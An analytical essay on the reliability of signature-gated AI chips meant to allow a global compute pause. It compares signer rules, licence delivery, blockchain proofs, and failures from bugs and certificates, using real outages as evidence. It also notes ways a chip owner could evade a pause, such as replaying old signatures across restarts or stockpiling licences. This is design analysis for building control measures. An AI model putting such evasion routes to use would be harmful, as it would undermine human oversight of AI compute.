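Supporters of a 3-of-3 rule can argue that it is meant to make refusal easy. If AI became dangerous, the governments with the most advanced systems might be the least willing to stop. A government that controlled two signers could keep every chip running under a 2-of-3 rule, but it would need to control all three under 3-of-3. The 3-of-3 rule might also make the scheme acceptable to rival powers, which may agree to depend on a shared switch only if each trusts some signer to use it against the others. Buterin prefers limits that apply equally to everyone over limits that one country forces on another. An accidental stop could be expensive, but it can end, whereas a pause that comes too late may be useless.

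This is a good argument for letting one signer refuse, but a much weaker one for letting one signer's vacancy or unpaid bill stop the chips, since in those cases nobody has judged that AI is dangerous. If each of the three signers needs its mandate renewed every year, and each renewal has a 2% chance of failing, institutional failures would cause a stop in about 6% of years. That is three times the 2% yearly chance of needing a pause assumed in the earlier example of stolen keys. Both 2% figures are guesses. But if most stops were institutional failures, governments would probably learn to bypass the gate, and it would then be less likely to work when a signer had a serious reason to refuse. A 3-of-3 rule therefore needs either unusually reliable institutions or a procedure for quickly replacing a signer that has stopped working.

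### Who signs next?

The simplest such rule is to name alternates. Each official who can authorize a signature would have several deputies, appointed in advance, who could act if the official died, resigned or could not travel. This works well for a single vacancy. But the deputies' terms also end, and a member that blocks the official's successor can block theirs too. The deputies also work for the same organization, so a lack of funds or a court order would stop all of them. A deputy must not be able to sign merely because the official has refused to, or a government could defeat a pause by persuading one deputy. The rules would need to define absence precisely and specify who declares it.

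Alternatively, officials could stay in office until somebody replaces them. If the Appellate Body's members had served this way, blocking new appointments would have kept the old judges in place and the body would have gone on hearing appeals. But anyone who liked the current official could block every successor. An official with an unlimited term would be accountable to nobody, and could still resign or die. Governments might also reject such a rule. The United States objected to how the Appellate Body had been deciding cases, so it would hardly have agreed to keep the same judges indefinitely. A mandate could likewise continue until members replaced it, which would prevent an accidental lapse but make an unsuitable signer very hard to remove.

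Neither rule helps if the organization itself closes. Another body would then have to take over its signing role. During the CVE scare, members of the programme's board announced a new non-profit that was ready to take over, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025). People could have chosen to follow a new catalogue, but chips would accept a successor's signatures only if it had the old signer's private key or a second key that the chips had trusted from the start.

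An automatic transfer of a signer's role would need a trigger, such as eight weeks without a signature. But that trigger would also apply to a signer that was deliberately withholding its signature, and the transfer could end the pause by giving the role to a body that was willing to sign. If the trigger were a formal finding that the signer had ceased to exist, someone would have to make that finding, and a deadlocked or bankrupt body may continue to exist legally for years. Leaving the decision to the signers would raise the same problems as letting them approve replacement keys.

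The transfer could also go wrong. Dismissed staff might refuse to hand over the smart cards, or two organizations might both claim to be the lawful successor. Giving the successor a copy of the key in advance would avoid a contested handover, but it would let the successor sign before it was authorized to. A dormant spare key built into the chips would be safer, if the signers could agree on who was entitled to activate it.

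Funding is easier to arrange in advance than authority. If each signer's ceremonies cost $10 million a year, probably an overestimate, ten years of signing by all three would cost $300 million, less than the lowest estimate for one day of idle equipment. The founders could pay the whole sum before the first gated chip went on sale. They would have to keep it outside the signers' ordinary budgets, because a rule like the UN's could otherwise require a signer to return it to its members as unspent funds.

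## What happens if valid signatures do not reach the chips?

Even when signers sign on time, the chips can still halt because the signatures never reach them. The risk depends heavily on which messages have to be sent. Buterin's scheme needs one short public message that works for every chip, while each of Petrie's security blocks has to send a request and receive its own reply.

### One broadcast or two billion replies

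Three signatures of a common type take up 192 bytes, or 384 characters in hexadecimal. Signers could put them on a website or read them out over shortwave radio, and an engineer at an isolated site could type them in during a phone call. A data centre that lets no data out can still receive them.

Security blocks must both send and receive data. Petrie estimates that each chip would have to send about 10 kilobytes of nonces at a time. He notes that this may worry operators who keep their data centres off outside networks, because the same channel could leak data. On his figures of a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, the authorizer would have to send two billion replies a day, or about 23,000 a second.

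Petrie's earlier firmware design falls between these two, because the regulator can sign each chip's licences in advance. Petrie suggests that chip manufacturers could distribute these licences from their existing servers, and that owners of disconnected chips could apply by email. The table compares the three designs for a million chips.

| | Global signature | Firmware licence | Security-block licence |
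|---|---|---|---|
| Data the site must send out | None | The chip's identity | A new nonce for every block |
| Messages to deliver per week | 3 signatures, copied to everyone | About 1 million | 14 billion |
| Can a site store it for later? | Yes, until it expires | Yes, until the chip uses it | No, it fits only the current nonce |
| Restart after a power cut | Load the same signature again, if the chip can tell the date | Use a spare licence | Contact the authorizer |

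The authorizer for security blocks would need to be far more reliable than a weekly publisher. At two licences a day, each licence has to last about 12 hours. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year, and any block that ran out during those hours would halt. Blocks could avoid this by renewing early, since a new licence adds to the remaining allowance. If they renewed with six hours left, the chips could keep running through a six-hour failure. The authorizer would then have a backlog of 500 million requests. If it could work 50% faster than normal, it would take another 12 hours to clear them.

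Since a chip needs nearly all of its blocks, it can run only as long as the block with the least allowance left. If even one licence in a million failed to arrive, about 1,000 of the million chips would be missing at least one after each round. The software would have to keep requesting replacements, which would add to the load.

### A blackout while the network is down

Security blocks reset their allowance to zero at power-on, so a blackout does much more harm if the network fails too. Suppose a site receives licences good for a week, and two days later a storm cuts both its electricity and its fibre links. When the electricity returns, the chips have no allowance, although their licences had five days left. They cannot reuse the old licences, so they stay halted until the site can reach the authorizer. Longer licences would not help, because the reset would erase the longer allowance too.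 Storms, earthquakes and wars often damage power and communications together, so both fail at once more often than their separate failure rates would suggest.

Batteries and generators help only if the chips stay on. An operator short of fuel would normally switch off idle machines, but here that would erase their allowances. Leaving them on and idle would be better, because a block subtracts from its allowance only when it performs an operation. A site running at a tenth of its usual rate could make a 12-hour allowance last about five days.

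Under the firmware design, a chip with three spare licences in its memory could survive three restarts, or about three weeks without contact if it never lost power. Petrie points out that owners could also save licences to keep their chips running after regulators stopped issuing them. He suggests that regulators could demand proof that a chip had used its old licences before issuing more.

Security blocks might also be able to use spare licences. In one variant Petrie describes, the nonce combines the block's identity with a count of the licences it has used. The block records the count by permanently changing tiny components called antifuses. An authorizer could predict the next few nonces and sign them in advance. Petrie suggests 2,000 antifuse bits per block, enough for a daily licence for five years plus about 175 extra restarts. But these spares would weaken a pause in the same way.

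A stored global signature looks much more convenient, since an operator can load it again after a blackout. The difficulty is that a chip that has just powered on has no record of how long ago it first accepted that signature. If the chip remembers only the highest week number it has used, the designer has two choices:

- The chip can reject a week number it has already used. A brief power cut would then stop it until the next weekly signature.
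- The chip can accept the same number again. Its owner could then switch it off and on every six days and run through an entire pause on one old signature.

The chip therefore needs either a clock that keeps running without outside power and that the owner cannot set back, or protected memory where it can save its remaining time. Clocks can fail too. Petrie says the chip must be able to modify the memory but outsiders must not. He guesses that existing chips have tens or hundreds of unused one-time fuse bits, which is too few to record every day of use for five years, since that would take about 1,825.

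### One company cut off

A single data centre usually loses its connection because of a local fault, such as a cut cable. If the signature is global, the operator can still receive it by phone or have someone bring it on a memory stick. Losing a company's whole network is more serious, because the tools for repairing it may fail at the same time.

This happened to Facebook on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, engineers ran a command to check the capacity of the network linking the company's data centres, and it disconnected all of them. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but had a bug (Facebook, 2021). Facebook's DNS servers were still running, but they were set to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, so they became unreachable. According to Martinho and Strickx, in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, the name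 facebook.com stopped working on Cloudflare's public resolver for about five and a half hours, from about 15:50 to 21:20 UTC.

Facebook also had a separate "out-of-band" network for reaching its equipment in emergencies, but that failed too. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down. The company still thought better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. It had long run drills that simulated losing a whole region, but had never simulated losing the entire network.

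If Facebook's machines had been gated by a weekly global signature with no slack, an outage of that length at a random time would have had about a 1 in 30 chance of including the signature's expiry. The engineers Facebook sent to restart systems could have carried the next signature in with them. If the chips had instead used security blocks that renewed every 12 hours, and only when their allowances ran out, about 46% of the chips would have come due for renewal during the outage. The engineers might also have made things worse, because power-cycling a machine before the connection returned would have wiped its chips' allowances.

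Failed requests also led to more requests during the outage, because apps kept retrying and people kept reloading pages. Martinho and Strickx reported that DNS resolvers were handling 30 times as many queries as usual. A similar increase would take the licence authorizer from 23,000 requests a second to nearly 700,000. Operators could limit the increase by making their software wait longer after each failed attempt.

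### A country cut off

Damage to undersea cables, a government shutdown of the internet or a war could isolate every data centre in a country. A global signature would still be very hard to keep out for a whole week. An embassy could receive it by satellite phone, or a neighbouring country could broadcast it by radio, and one copy inside the country would be enough for all of its data centres.

Petrie recommends that licences that answer nonces stay valid for several days, to give operators time to find another route, such as a satellite link or the physical transport of storage devices. A site with 100,000 chips and 1,000 blocks on each would send out about 1 gigabyte of nonces and receive at least 6.4 gigabytes of licences in each round. A satellite link of 100 megabits a second could carry all of this in about ten minutes.

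A courier could carry the same data on a small disk but would have to make the round trip before the current licences ran out. If a chip lost power in the meantime, it would presumably lose its old nonces, making the licences on the disk useless. Satellite links would also be strained if hospitals, banks and the armed forces all needed them at once, and an enemy could jam them.

The two kinds of permission also give governments different powers. A government that shuts down its country's internet could let the global signature through to its own data centres and try to keep it from private ones, but any private operator who obtained a copy could keep running its chips. If security blocks depended on a foreign authorizer, the authorizer's host government could halt a rival's chips by blocking the rival's requests, which gives governments a strong reason to reject the design. Petrie mentions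 domestic regulators as possible authorizers. This would remove the dependence on a foreign connection, but each government could then keep its own chips running during a pause.

### When the publishing service fails

A worldwide delivery failure is most likely to start with the service that issues the permissions. Apple had a failure of this kind on 12 November 2020. When somebody opened an app on a Mac, the computer contacted Apple to check that the developer's certificate was still valid. According to the incident report Apple filed with Mozilla, the trouble lasted from 11:54 to 13:43 Pacific time. Apple's monitoring raised an alarm 52 minutes after it began. Staff soon found that the system behind the checks was healthy and that the fault was in the content delivery network, the servers that pass the answers on to users.

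Many Macs slowed down or could not open apps. Daring Fireball (2020) explained that the check was designed to let apps open when the Mac was offline, but not to handle a reachable server that did not reply. Disconnected Macs therefore worked better than connected ones. Apple then promised stronger protection against server failures and an opt-out for users, according to iMore's *Apple addresses Mac privacy concerns, promises new encrypted protocol*. Apple's support page now describes the connection used for a related malware check as "resilient to server failures".

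Apple could let an app open without a response from its server because the check was one of several protections. A chip that could run indefinitely without new permission would no longer be gated. But its designers can avoid the fault that affected Macs by letting the chip work normally on its current permission while it waits for the next one. An unresponsive server would then do no harm until that permission ran out.

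Any number of organizations, such as universities, newspapers and cloud companies, could also host copies of a global signature under different domain names. A dishonest or broken host could offer an old signature or none, but it could not forge a new one, and operators could get the current signature from another host. Publication would fail only if all the hosts failed together or the signers failed to send them the signature.

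Copying the authorizer for security blocks is harder, because every working copy needs a private key. Ten sites in different countries would make an outage much less likely, but each would have to guard equipment that could sign at any hour. Firmware licences avoid most of this problem, because ordinary servers can distribute files the regulator has already signed.

### Proof of publication on a blockchain

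The optional proof of publication in *d/acc* would stop signers from privately giving signatures to one favoured government during a pause. The signatures would have to appear on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain, so anyone could copy them by the time the government had proof of publication. Buterin suggests a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Such a proof can be short enough for a chip to check without downloading the ledger.

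The proof would travel with the signatures, so an isolated site could still receive both by hand. But the blockchain, like the three signers, would have to work every week. Buterin doesn't say which blockchain he has in mind, but Ethereum, which he co-founded, is an obvious candidate. Its participants, called validators, deposit money as a stake and vote on each new block of entries. A block becomes final once validators with two-thirds of the stake have backed it in the required votes, which normally takes about 15 minutes, according to CoinTurk's *Ethereum’da büyük değişim sinyali, süre 1 dakikanın altına inebilir*. Chips would presumably have to accept only proofs based on a final block. Otherwise a small group of validators could produce a block in private and use it to make the proof.

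Ethereum's main network has lost finality twice, for about 25 minutes on 11 May 2023 and about 64 minutes the next day, according to *Cascading Network Effects on Ethereum's Finality* (Thiery, 2023). Validators had broadcast votes that were valid but out of date. Two of the programs validators use, Prysm and Teku, were so busy checking these votes that they could not keep up with their other tasks. At the worst point, validators with only 30.7% of the stake were voting. The network kept adding blocks, although up to 21 of the 32 scheduled in a period were missing, and it recovered without anyone intervening.

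A similar fault nearly stopped finality on 4 December 2025. Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems* reports that nearly all computers running Prysm were overloaded and that participation fell to 75%, not far above the two-thirds needed. The fall roughly matched Prysm's share of the network, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Post Fusaka issues summary*. If Prysm had run more than a third of the network, finality would have stopped for a time. The Prysm team later warned that another program, Lighthouse, might be running more than 56% of the network, so a bug in Lighthouse alone could stop finality. The team's list of main-network incidents includes no later loss of finality.

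These failures would hardly have threatened a weekly signature, because a 64-minute delay would do no harm if the signers published a few hours before the old signature expired. A much longer failure happened on Holesky, an Ethereum test network, where the Ethereum Foundation (2025) had scheduled an upgrade for 24 February 2025. A configuration error sent most of the network onto the wrong version of the ledger, and Coinspeaker's *Ethereum Pectra Upgrade Attains Finality on Holesky Testnet Overcoming Disruption* reports that finality did not return until 10 March.

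Nixo (2025), in *Checkpoint*, explains that the error was specific to the test networks. Recovery took a lot of coordination because many independent operators ran Holesky. The main network also has many independent operators, but they have real money at stake and would presumably respond faster. If a loss there lasted two weeks, several days of slack would run out and every gated chip would stop, even if all three signers had done their job.

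A blockchain can also lose entries it has already recorded. In 2026, an attacker exploited a bug in Litecoin, and its operators replaced 13 blocks, which took over three hours, according to Protos' *Litecoin had to eat its own insults about Solana's downtime*. If the weekly signatures had been in one of those blocks, the signers might have had to publish them again, and any chip that had already accepted the proof would have relied on an entry no longer in the ledger.

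The proof would also give more people the power to stop the chips. On Ethereum, validators with just over a third of the stake could block finality by refusing to vote, and so act together as a fourth signer that no treaty had appointed. Ethereum's defence is the inactivity leak, which gradually reduces the stake of absent validators while finality is missing, until those still voting hold two-thirds of what remains. Buterin's 3-of-3 rule has no equivalent for an absent signer. Even on Ethereum, the leak can be slow and costly. It was part of Holesky's recovery, and Beiko (2025) wrote in *Holesky and Hoodi Testnet Updates* that the network would need about a year to finish removing the validators that had left.

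Upgrades may be a greater danger than short outages. A chip needs rules for deciding which blocks are final. Rules built into the circuit must stay correct for as long as the chip is in use, but Ethereum's developers change the network regularly. CoinTurk reports that Luca Zanolini, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, described a redesign that could finalize blocks in under a minute and might have a smaller committee of validators take over block production and voting. He expected the developers to present it in 2029 or 2030. Chips built before then might reject every proof from the redesigned network, even if it ran reliably.

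Designers could let chips accept a proof from any one of several blockchains, so that the failure or redesign of one would not stop the chips. But signers who wanted to favour one government would then need only the smallest or least independent of those blockchains to cooperate.

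## How could a bug or an expired certificate stop working chips?

A chip can receive a valid signature on time and still halt, because the circuits and software that check the signature can have faults of their own. The harm depends mainly on what it takes to get the chip running again:

- A temporary lockout ends when the operator sends the chip something over the network, such as a corrected message or new firmware. One engineer can free a whole fleet this way.
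- A lockout that needs a visit ends only when somebody works on each machine, as after the CrowdStrike update of 2024. A million chips in servers of eight would mean 125,000 visits. A hundred technicians who each repaired 50 servers a day would need 25 days.
- Permanent damage, or "bricking", leaves a chip that nobody can restart, so the owner has to replace it.

The same mistake can have any of these effects, depending on where it is. In Petrie's firmware design, the manufacturer could patch most of the gate, because the code that reads licences and the regulator's public key are part of the firmware, but it could not restore a blown fuse. In his security blocks, the signature check, the counter and the public key are fixed circuitry. Correcting the circuit would help only chips not yet made, and Petrie notes that new hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture. The manufacturer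 could still patch the software around the blocks, such as the code that collects nonces and hands out licences. Signers can also sometimes avoid a fault in the circuit by changing what they send.

### Clocks and counters

A gate that relies on calendar dates needs a clock. If the clock loses power and restarts from its factory date, the chip may reject this week's signature as not yet valid. If the clock runs fast, the chip may reject a fresh signature as expired. The owner of an ordinary computer would correct the clock, but a gated chip must not let its owner set the clock back.

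Designers could let the chip move its clock forward whenever it received a validly signed message with a later date. This would correct a slow clock. But if the signers typed a future year by mistake, every chip that accepted the message would set its clock too far ahead and then reject the correct dates.

A week number avoids the need for a clock, but the chip has to store it. An eight-bit week counter can only go up to 255, so a chip that used one would run normally for almost five years and then reach the limit. Every chip with that circuit would stop permanently in the same week. Eight more bits would make the counter last over 1,200 years, so the mistake is easy to avoid, but a test that covered only the first few years would miss it.

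In August 2008, a date fault hit customers using VMware's ESX software, which lets one server run many separate "virtual machines". According to VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008), developers had mistakenly left a time limit switched on in the released version of an update. The chief executive explained in a letter, quoted in Campus Technology's *VMware's Updates Cause Problems, CEO Apologizes* (2008), that the product licence expired when a server's clock reached midnight at the start of 12 August. After that, administrators could not start virtual machines or move running ones to another server. Since each server went by its own clock, the fault presumably reached Asia first.

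VMware suggested setting the clock back, but warned that this could break databases, mail servers and other programs that need the right time. Its notice also said that VMware could not open a back door in the licensing code within the hour, because there was none. The company issued a temporary patch the next day and was reissuing the whole update by 14 August (Ferguson, 2008, *VMware Releases New ESX and ESXi 3.5 Update*). VMware said that "many" customers and partners had found the problem, without giving a number, and blamed a gap in its testing.

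This case closely resembles gated chips. Paying customers had sound hardware and a valid right to use the software, but a date check stopped them anyway. Owners of gated chips would have fewer workarounds, because a secure gate cannot let them change the clock and should not contain a back door. VMware's customers also saw a clear error message that the product had expired, with an instruction to check the date. If a chip reported only "no valid signature", its operator would not know whether the fault was in the signers, the network or the chip.

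### The signature check

Some faults in a signature check appear only with certain signatures. ECDSA, the signature method in Petrie's main design, produces two large numbers, each usually stored in 32 bytes. About one in 256 of these numbers starts with a zero byte, and some software drops leading zeros to save space. If the signers' software did this but the chip accepted only 32-byte numbers, the chip would reject some valid signatures.

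Under Buterin's scheme, three signatures a week contain six of these numbers, so the chance of hitting the fault in any week would be about 2.3%. On average, the chips would work for 43 weeks before all of them rejected the same message. Security blocks would expose the fault much sooner, because about 16 million of their two billion daily licences would fail on the first day. Each affected block could request another licence. Engineers would probably find the problem in early trials, before it stopped anything important.

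Even if the fault were in the circuit, signers could end such a stop by signing the same message again. ECDSA normally uses a new random number each time, so the new signature would be different and would probably have no leading zero. But somebody would first have to work out why the chips were rejecting a signature that every other computer accepted, and the signers would then have to hold another key ceremony.

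The circuit's small size supports Petrie's view that standard verification can limit flaws in the blocks. A compact ECDSA checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, so engineers can examine it far more thoroughly than a whole accelerator with 80 billion transistors. However, verification shows only that the circuit follows its specification. The specification may be wrong, or the signers' software may not follow it, as in the example of the missing zeros.

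### Random numbers

Petrie proposes that each security block generate nonces with a ring oscillator, a small loop of gates whose timing varies unpredictably. If the oscillator got stuck and produced the same nonce every time, the owner could reuse one old licence indefinitely. This would be a security failure, but it wouldn't stop the chip.

To catch a stuck generator, a designer would probably add a circuit that tests whether its output looks random. Such a test sometimes rejects good output. If it wrongly rejected one nonce in a million, a million chips generating two billion nonces a day between them would have about 2,000 false alarms a day. If the block responded by generating another nonce, nobody would notice. But if it treated the alarm as tampering and shut down permanently, about half the chips would be disabled within a year.

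Petrie's alternative blocks, which count licences instead of generating random numbers, need a high voltage to record each licence in an antifuse. Several blocks would probably share the circuit that supplies this voltage. If that circuit failed, none of them could record another licence. A secure block would have to refuse any licence it could not record, so the failure could brick the chip.

### The stored allowance

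A new licence adds to whatever allowance a security block has left, so the counter has to be large enough for the total. A 50-bit counter can hold about 1.13 × 10^15, which is enough for the 10^15 in Petrie's sample licence. If an operator renewed such a licence when half of it was left, the total would be 1.5 × 10^15. The counter would pass its maximum, start again from zero and end at about 0.37 × 10^15, leaving the chip with less than the 0.5 × 10^15 it had before the renewal. An operator who always waited until the counter reached zero before renewing would never see the fault.

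Some of Petrie's defences against tampering also erase the allowance on purpose. In the firmware design, the chip can compare several meters of its own usage, but this only deters an attacker if a mismatch carries a penalty, such as losing the rest of the current licence. Two clocks that nobody had tampered with could drift slightly apart and trigger the same penalty. In the security blocks, detectors can reset the counter if they detect a voltage glitch, a brief disturbance that attackers use to make circuits skip a check. An AI chip's power draw changes sharply as it works, so normal operation could set off an overly sensitive detector.

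These false alarms would lock the chip only temporarily, since a new licence restores the allowance. But Petrie also lists tamper-proofing that automatically destroys the chip during a physical attack, and a false alarm there would destroy the chip permanently.

A chip can also run out of places to record its licences. If a chip had 100 unused fuse bits and used one for each weekly licence and one for each monthly restart, it would run out in about 19 months and could accept no more licences. Larger licences would delay this. A firmware update could also keep the chip working by making it request fresh authorization from the regulator at each start, which Petrie suggests for chips without suitable memory. If the fault were in a fixed circuit, a firmware update could not fix it.

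### The update path

Firmware can be repaired only if the chip still accepts updates, so when the gate stops the chip from computing, it should keep the parts that receive and check new firmware running.

Operators often fix a bad software update by going back to the previous version, but a gated chip may not allow this. Petrie's design relies on rollback protection, a permanent record of the lowest firmware version that the chip may load. It stops an owner from installing an old version that has no gate or has a known weakness. If a faulty release has already raised that record, the manufacturer must sign a new release with a higher version number, even if it contains the old code. This might add hours or days to an outage. If the faulty release has also broken the updating software, someone may have to visit each machine, and some chips may be beyond repair.

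The update service may also depend on a certificate that expires. Microsoft says the certificates behind Windows Update have a preset end date, according to TechSpot's *Windows PCs with outdated certificates will stop receiving security updates* (2026). Windows Forum's *Windows Update Certificate Expiry in 2027* (2026) reports that devices which update directly from Microsoft need certain patches by 17 May or 19 June 2027, or they may lose access to the service. A computer that is switched off until after its deadline could lose that access, and its owner would have to install the patch some other way. A gated chip stored in a warehouse could have the same problem, and it could not do any work until it was patched.

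### Ten thousand blocks that must all work

Petrie's security blocks make tampering hard because an attacker has to defeat thousands of them. But the chip also stops working if any one of them fails. If each of 10,000 blocks independently had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips would fail. If the chance were one in 100,000, nearly 10% would.

Factory tests would catch most faults present from the start, and the manufacturer would discard those chips or sell them as slower models. Chips already in use would stop because of faults that develop later, as circuits age. These faults would appear one chip at a time over several years, so they could not cause a worldwide stop. They could still be expensive, since 1% of the world's stock of AI chips represents $8–10 billion of equipment.

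Spare units would make chips much less likely to fail. Accelerators contain many copies of the same processing unit, and manufacturers commonly switch off a faulty copy and sell the chip with the rest. If each unit had its own security blocks, a failed block would disable only that unit. The table shows what share of chips would fail with zero, one or two spare units.

| Chance that a given block fails | No spare units | One spare unit | Two spare units |
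|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 0.005% | Under 0.0001% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.47% | 0.015% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 26% | 8% |

Spare units do not weaken the gate, because a unit with a failed block stays off and the others still need licences. But they cannot replace parts that the whole chip shares, such as the connections to memory. If 200 of the 10,000 blocks controlled shared parts, and each block had a one in 100,000 chance of failing, about 0.2% of chips would fail however many spare units they had.

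For shared parts, designers could put blocks in groups of three and let the chip run if at least two blocks in each group approved. A group would fail only if at least two of its blocks did. Even if all 10,000 blocks were grouped, only about one chip in a million would fail at the one-in-100,000 block failure rate. This would weaken security, because each group needs a small circuit to count the approvals, and an attacker could target those 3,333 circuits instead of the 10,000 blocks. The counting circuits can also fail.

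Other defences against tampering reduce reliability in the same way. Petrie suggests giving each block several counters so that changing one would not be enough. If the block halts whenever any counter reads zero, each extra counter is another part that can stop it. Using several block designs on one chip also adds risk. If the chip needs all four of its block designs to work, and each has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes it reject valid licences, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is almost 4%.

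A design flaw would be far more serious than a worn-out block because every copy of the design would have it. The calculation above applies only if blocks fail independently. Spare units would not help if every unit had the same faulty counter.

### The same message everywhere at once

Software companies usually limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few machines first, watching for trouble, and then gradually extending it to the rest. Chip manufacturers could release new firmware this way, but signers cannot stage a global signature, because every chip needs the same message for the same week. If a new date, key or message format exposes a bug, the bug will affect every chip that has it at the same time. Signing separately for each region would allow a staged release, but it would also let signers leave a region running during a pause.

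Google's outage of 12 June 2025 shows how a bug can get through a careful release. Google Cloud uses a program called Service Control to check whether each request is authorized and within the customer's limits. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the company added a new check on 29 May and introduced it region by region. The rollout caused no problems because none of the data in use at the time triggered the new code.

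At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, somebody entered a policy change that contained blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. In every region, the new code tried to read the blank fields and crashed, then restarted and crashed again. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had built in a "red button" to switch off the new check, and had used it everywhere within 40 minutes. Most regions recovered soon afterwards, but in one large region in the central United States, so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded a database. Recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes. The outage also disabled Google's status page, so customers waited about an hour for the first report.

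Google had tested the code in stages but sent the data everywhere at once, as a weekly global signature would be. A fault in such a signature could therefore spread in much the same way, although Google's outage was not caused by an expired signature or certificate. Google's remedies are harder to copy. It promised to distribute such data gradually and to make the check fail open, so that requests go through when the check breaks. A signature gate has to fail closed, and a red button to bypass it would be a second key to every chip.

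On 27 February 2026 a similar failure affected AI services directly, when a configuration change disrupted a safety filter that serves all of Google's Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's incident record, customers in the United States and on the worldwide service saw more errors for one hour and 58 minutes, until engineers had reversed the change. The models became partly unavailable even though the filter was a separate system.

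Signers could find many bugs in advance with test chips. A manufacturer could make a few chips that trusted a test key and send them messages for every week of the next ten years. This would take very little time, since there would be only about 520 messages, and it would reveal a counter that was too small or a date that the chip misread. But the test chips would trust a different key from real chips, so they could not reveal a fault that depended on the real key or on a particular real signature.

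The most realistic test would use genuine future signatures on ordinary chips, but anyone who copied those signatures could keep chips running through a pause. To limit that risk, the signers could make next week's signature a few days early and try it on a sample of chips before everyone needed it. They would still have time to correct a bad message, and a leak would expose only one week's permissions, rather than the year's worth exposed by testing a year ahead.

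### Certificates with a date inside

A certificate is a signed file that links a public key to its owner, and it normally has an expiry date. After that date, programs that check the date stop accepting the key, even if nobody has lost or stolen the matching private key.

On 6 December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson software that manages phones' data connections cut mobile service in several countries. The problem affected two versions of the software, according to Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018). According to *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom, the certificate expired at 04:30 and the software failed. The outage affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, and the company needed almost 23 hours to restore full service.

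SoftBank's 4G service in Japan failed nationwide from 1:39 pm to 6:04 pm, according to its *Apology for mobile communication service troubles* (2018). It began failing nine minutes after the failure started in Britain, allowing for the time difference. The Japan Times' *Ericsson boss apologizes faulty software behind huge SoftBank service disruption* (2018) reported that people could not call for an ambulance or report a fire. OpenSignal's *Multiple operators across the globe hit simultaneously by Ericsson network outage* (2018) also measured a sudden drop at Mobifone in Vietnam, where service took seven hours to return to normal. TelecomTV's *Ericsson apologises for software fault that brought down cellular networks* cited press reports that 11 countries were affected.

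Of these cases, this is the closest to a worldwide chip stop. Companies on different continents, with separate networks and staff, lost service within minutes of each other because the software they used from the same supplier contained the same expiry date. Ofcom found that Ericsson had hardcoded the certificate into its software and had not told O2 of the risk. O2's acceptance tests were not designed to catch such an error, and Ofcom concluded that O2 had taken all appropriate steps beforehand. A chip's owner could take similar care and still be unable to see an expiry date in the manufacturer's code.

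Finding a fix that worked took about 12 hours, about half of the outage. O2 then restored service in phases to avoid overloading the network. If the fault had been in fixed circuitry, knowing the cause would not have been enough to restore service.

Google's Chromecast, a device that plays video from a phone on a television, had a similar failure in March 2025. The second-generation Chromecast and the Chromecast Audio relied on a certificate authority's certificate to vouch for each device's own. That certificate expired on 9 March after ten years, according to Dataconomy's *Your Chromecast might work again* (2025). Google's apps then reported an "untrusted device". The devices themselves still worked with unofficial apps such as VLC, according to Slashdot's *As Chromecast outage drags on, fix could be days to weeks away*.

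Some owners reset their devices to factory settings and then could not set them up again, so Google asked people not to do this. Google (2025) reported on its support forum that it began sending out new firmware on 13 March and that by 17 March it had fixed the devices nobody had reset. Devices that had been reset needed a new version of the phone app, which reached everyone on 20 March, 11 days after the failure. The new certificate authority is valid until 2045.

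Gated chips resemble this case only partly. Here the phone apps rejected the devices, and Google could fix the problem by updating either one. A gated chip does the check itself, so changing the software around it would not make it run. But operators in a hurry could repeat the owners' mistake. Restarting a halted machine is a natural first step, and with Petrie's security blocks it would erase any allowance that was left.

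### Why most PCs kept starting in 2026

A much larger set of certificates expired in 2026 without a comparable outage. Secure Boot, a feature of PC firmware that checks the signatures on software loaded before Windows starts, relied on Microsoft certificates issued in 2011. One expired on 24 June and another on 27 June, without mass failures, according to Centrum.cz's *Certifikáty oficiálně vyprší už v říjnu 2026* (2026). The certificate for the Windows boot loader, the program that starts the operating system, expired on 19 October, according to Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot*. Five days later, Maldonado (2026) wrote in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* that PCs without the replacement certificates were still starting.

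The PCs kept starting because the signatures Microsoft had already made stayed valid after the certificates expired. Microsoft could no longer sign new material with the old certificates, however. Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026) explains that a PC with only the old certificates can no longer receive new entries for its list of forbidden boot programs. The PC still runs and installs ordinary Windows updates, but it gradually loses protection against malicious software that loads before Windows.

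Replacing the certificates caused trouble on some machines. At a question-and-answer session in July, administrators complained of computers that repeatedly prompted for the recovery key to their encrypted disks, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (2026). Microsoft answered that these prompts were not an expected part of the update and usually indicated a firmware problem on the particular device. Some older HP laptops needed a manual update. Microsoft has not published how many PCs still lack the new certificates, Centrum.cz reports, so it is unknown how many would have stopped under a stricter rule.

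Secure Boot is only loosely similar to a signature gate, because it checks who signed the software and not whether the signer still approves. If gated chips were as lenient about expiry as Secure Boot, they would never stop. But designers could enforce expiry on the weekly permission alone and leave expiry dates out of everything else on the chip. Petrie's blocks already do this, since a hardwired public key is a number with no date, so they could not fail the way Ericsson's software did.

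Certificates would still expire elsewhere, such as on the website that publishes the signatures or in the software a data centre uses to distribute them. An operator could get around those failures by carrying a global signature to the machines by hand. But security blocks need an answer to each nonce, so an expired certificate on the authorizer's server could stop their chips until somebody renewed it.

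## How do signing interval and grace period trade against pause speed?

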